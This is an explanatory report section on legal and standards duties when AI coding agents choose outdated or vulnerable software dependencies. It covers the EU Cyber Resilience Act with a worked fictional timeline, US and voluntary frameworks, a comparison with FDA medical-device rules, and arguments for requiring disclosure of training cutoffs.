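Fixing a flaw can be harder when an agent has chosen a very old version. Manufacturers must supply security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. But Singla and colleagues found that fixing agents' vulnerable choices often requires a new major version. That upgrade may change how the product behaves, so the manufacturer may find it hard to separate the security fix from new features.

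The manufacturer's duties continue even if the product stays the same while its surroundings change. If researchers find a flaw in a component two years after the sale, the manufacturer has to deal with it. But the Act covers only security, so a deprecated call that still works is not a breach, and a calculation that gives a slightly different result under NumPy 2 usually is not one either.

The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain that the Act covers programs people install but not standalone online services. Using an agent to maintain only a website therefore usually creates no duties under the Act, although another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, sets security duties for many cloud and digital services. A company's own online service counts as part of a product if the installed program needs it to perform one of its functions. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes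 that the Act covers open-source software only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. The volunteers who maintain an old library usually have no duty under the Act, so the company that built the library into its product remains responsible.

Installable harnesses such as Codex CLI are probably also products under the Act, and their makers will have to fix flaws in them. It is less clear whether a model's tendency to specify vulnerable software versions would count as a flaw in the harness, because the vulnerability ends up in someone else's product.

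### Older products and small changes

Products that go on sale before 11 December 2027 are subject only to the reporting duties, unless someone modifies them substantially after that date. An agent could make such a modification in an ordinary update. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, under the Commission's July 2026 guidance even a security update can qualify if it changes the product's dependency structure in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment. The amount of code changed does not determine whether an update qualifies. The security firm SCHUTZWERK's article *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) gives a persistent login and a diagnostics export as examples of small features that could qualify, because they can expose new data or add a dependency.

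SCHUTZWERK recommends a short security review before every release that lists new interfaces, permissions and dependencies. Teams that let agents merge their own changes need this review most, because without it nobody might notice that a release contains changes the risk assessment didn't cover.

The guidance is not binding, but authorities will probably use it to interpret the rules consistently, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers have little else to rely on, because as of July 2026 the EU had not yet officially listed any technical standard they could follow to be presumed compliant, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

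### A worked case

An imaginary Dutch company with 30 employees sells an invoicing program that customers install. It first goes on sale on 6 March 2028, when the whole Act applies. Five days earlier, the company's agent added a library that reads PDF files, writing the version number, 2.3.1, from memory. The library's maintainers had disclosed a serious flaw in that version in 2027 and fixed it in 2.3.4. A reviewer approved the change without checking the version.

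| Date | Event | What the company has to do | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The agent adds the library | Check the component with due care | Version, source of the version, result of the check, name of the approver |
| 6 March | The program goes on sale | Make sure it has no known exploitable vulnerabilities | Risk assessment and list of components |
| 20 March | A scan reports the flaw | Assess and fix it without delay | Time of the alert, whether the product can reach the flawed code, decision |
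| 3 April, 09:00 | A customer reports a break-in | Assess the report without delay | Time and content of the report |
| 4 April, 15:00 | The company is reasonably certain that an attacker used the flaw in its program | Inform the affected users | Evidence and exact time |
| 5 April, 15:00 | 24 hours later | Have sent an early warning | Copy of the warning |
| 7 April, 15:00 | 72 hours later | Have sent a fuller notification | Copy of the notification |
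| 10 April | The company releases a fix | Offer it to users free of charge | Release note and update |
| 24 April | 14 days after the fix | Have sent the final report | Copy of the report |

The company had to notice the flaw before 6 March, because it was already public when the program went on sale. A version check when the agent edited the manifest would have caught the flaw. If the program could never reach the flawed code, the company could argue that the flaw was not exploitable, but would need a written analysis to support this.

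By 20 March the company knew about the flaw but had no duty to report it, because only actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents are reportable. SCHUTZWERK lists three questions for a flaw in a component: whether the product contains the vulnerable code, whether that code is reachable in the product, and whether someone is exploiting it in the product. The company also did not have to tell the library's maintainers, because they already knew. It did have to fix the flaw without delay, and a good fix on 21 March could have prevented the break-in.

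The 24 hours started on 4 April, when the company's first assessment established with reasonable certainty that an attacker had exploited the flaw in its own program. The company sends its reports through a single EU platform, which passes them to the Dutch incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. As of September 2026, the platform did not record the moment when a manufacturer became aware of exploitation, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, so the company's own file has to show it:

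```yaml
component: pdf-import 2.3.1       # fixed in 2.3.4
on_sale_since: 2028-03-06
version_came_from: model memory   # registry not queried
first_signal: 2028-04-03 09:00    # customer report
reachable: yes, through the import screen
exploited: yes, at one customer
reasonably_certain: 2028-04-04 15:00
early_warning_due: 2028-04-05 15:00
```

If its turnover or balance sheet is also small, a company this size is exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not for missing the later ones. Blaming the agent would not help, because the duties belong to the manufacturer. The company might recover some money from the agent's provider if their contract allows it.

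The company must support the program until at least March 2033, unless customers are expected to use it for less time, and must keep its technical documentation until at least March 2038. A hosted model will probably have been retired long before then, so nobody will be able to rerun it to see why it chose version 2.3.1. The agent's log should therefore record whether each version came from the registry or from the model's memory.

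If the same events had happened in late 2026, only the rows from 3 April onwards would matter, because the duties to choose components carefully and fix flaws would not yet apply. The reporting duties apply even to products that went on sale years ago, and according to Addleshaw Goddard they continue after support ends. Manufacturers do not have to report exploitation they knew about before 11 September 2026.

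A very new version can also create a duty to report. If the agent had installed a malicious release, like those of axios in March 2026, and the company had shipped it, the malicious code in the product would count as a severe incident. The first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. Many companies may be unprepared. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act.

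### The United States and voluntary standards

The United States has no general law like the Cyber Resilience Act for commercial software, but a company that leaves a known flaw unfixed can still face action under consumer-protection law. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax had not patched a known flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source component, and attackers used it to take data on about 147 million people. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities. The case would have been much the same if an agent had been involved.

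Most American and international documents on AI systems in use are voluntary. The main ones come from NIST, the standards bodies ISO and IEC, and OpenSSF. The White House budget office also sets rules for federal agencies.

| Document | Status | What it asks for | An unchanged model in changed surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary | Monitoring of a system's function and behaviour in production, and plans for incidents and changes | Covered, in general terms |
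| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | A management system for AI, including monitoring, repairs and updates | Covered: its guidance mentions systems whose performance changes without further training |
| OpenSSF's guide to instructions for AI code assistants (2025) | Voluntary | Security instructions to give to the assistant, including on dependencies | Covered only as far as the instructions lead to a check |
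| Budget office memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Binding on federal agencies, for "high-impact" AI | Continuing monitoring of performance and harm | Covered, including changes in the context of use |

Under the first two documents, an organisation should monitor its systems but can choose the measures, so it could follow both and never test for outdated knowledge. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has a process for managing AI, so a customer who wants to know about outdated code should also ask for the monitoring results.

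Instructions like those in OpenSSF's guide are easy to adopt but weak on their own, as was the advice to avoid CVEs in Wang and colleagues' test. The guide is more useful as a source of rules for a hook to enforce.

NIST's newer work explains why the standards are so general. In 2025 NIST held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers on monitoring AI systems after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that people across the field agree monitoring is needed, but that tested methods and even common terms are still at an early stage. Of the six kinds of monitoring it describes, outdated knowledge belongs mainly under functionality, which covers whether a system continues to work as intended. The report lists detecting drift as an unsolved difficulty in that category. It includes who should monitor, and how often, among the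 open questions, and it imposes no duties. In January 2026 NIST also asked for public comments on how to secure AI agents.

### A comparison with medical devices

US regulation of medical devices shows what more detailed rules could look like. A manufacturer normally needs new approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a device. Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

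The FDA's guidance divides such a plan into three parts. A software team could use the same parts for replacing the model behind its agent:

| Part of the plan | Medical example | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Retrain a scan-reading model on images from new scanners | Replace the model with its successor |
| Protocol for making and testing them | Test data, required accuracy and update procedure | Canary and control tasks, required pass rates and a way back to the old model |
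| Assessment of their effects | Risk of missed disease in some groups of patients | Risk of code for newer library versions than the project uses |

The guidance consists of recommendations, but a manufacturer that relies on an authorised plan must follow that plan. The coding version would be voluntary but still useful, because the team would set the required pass rates before seeing how the new model performs.

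These plans cover changes to the device. When a model stays the same but hospitals buy new scanners, other rules apply. Manufacturers must investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days. Since 2023, makers of new devices that can connect to the internet have also had to give the FDA a list of software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale. Even this field has no settled method for detecting drift, and in September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use.

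### Should the law require disclosure and testing?

Some laws already require developers to disclose when they collected their training data. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template asks for the latest date of data collection. Providers have had to do this for new models since August 2025 and have until August 2027 for older ones. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to state the period in which they collected their data. Operators cannot tell from these dates which library versions a model writes code for by default.

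A more specific duty could require developers to publish each model's cutoff, the release dates of the software versions it writes, and its results on recently changed APIs. The best argument for it is that one developer can run a test that thousands of operators would otherwise have to repeat. Such tests can cost little, as Jia's audit did. Developers also don't always publish usable dates voluntarily, as with Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

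Supporters can also point to gaps in product law. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover errors unrelated to security or most websites. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for failing to supply security updates. It is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost private data. A business that loses money because an agent's code rounds amounts incorrectly would have to rely on its contract.

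Opponents of a specific duty can reply that the existing rules apply whatever the cause of a flaw. People choose old versions too, as the outdated pinned versions in Maven packages show. A rule that covers only AI would treat the same vulnerable library differently depending on who added it. The manufacturer can also best prevent the problem, because it controls the manifest, the hooks and the release.

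Disclosing cutoffs could even mislead operators, as the comparison of Qwen3.5-397B with Kimi-K2.5 showed. A developer's test of the model alone would also be a poor measure of how a complete agent performs when it looks up every version in the registry.

A testing duty would be hard to write into law because an official set of tasks would need constant replacement, as canary tasks do. Technical standards also take a long time to agree on, and the European Union gave late standards as one reason for postponing its rules for high-risk AI systems.

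The case for disclosure is stronger than the case for compulsory testing. Developers could easily publish a model's training cutoff and the median release date of the versions it uses when writing code with a few dozen common libraries. The median date would avoid the confusion over Qwen and Kimi. No study has tested whether such disclosure would reduce outdated code, so a voluntary format would be a reasonable start. Tests of the whole agent are better left to the company that ships the software, because the results depend on that company's harness, documentation and project.
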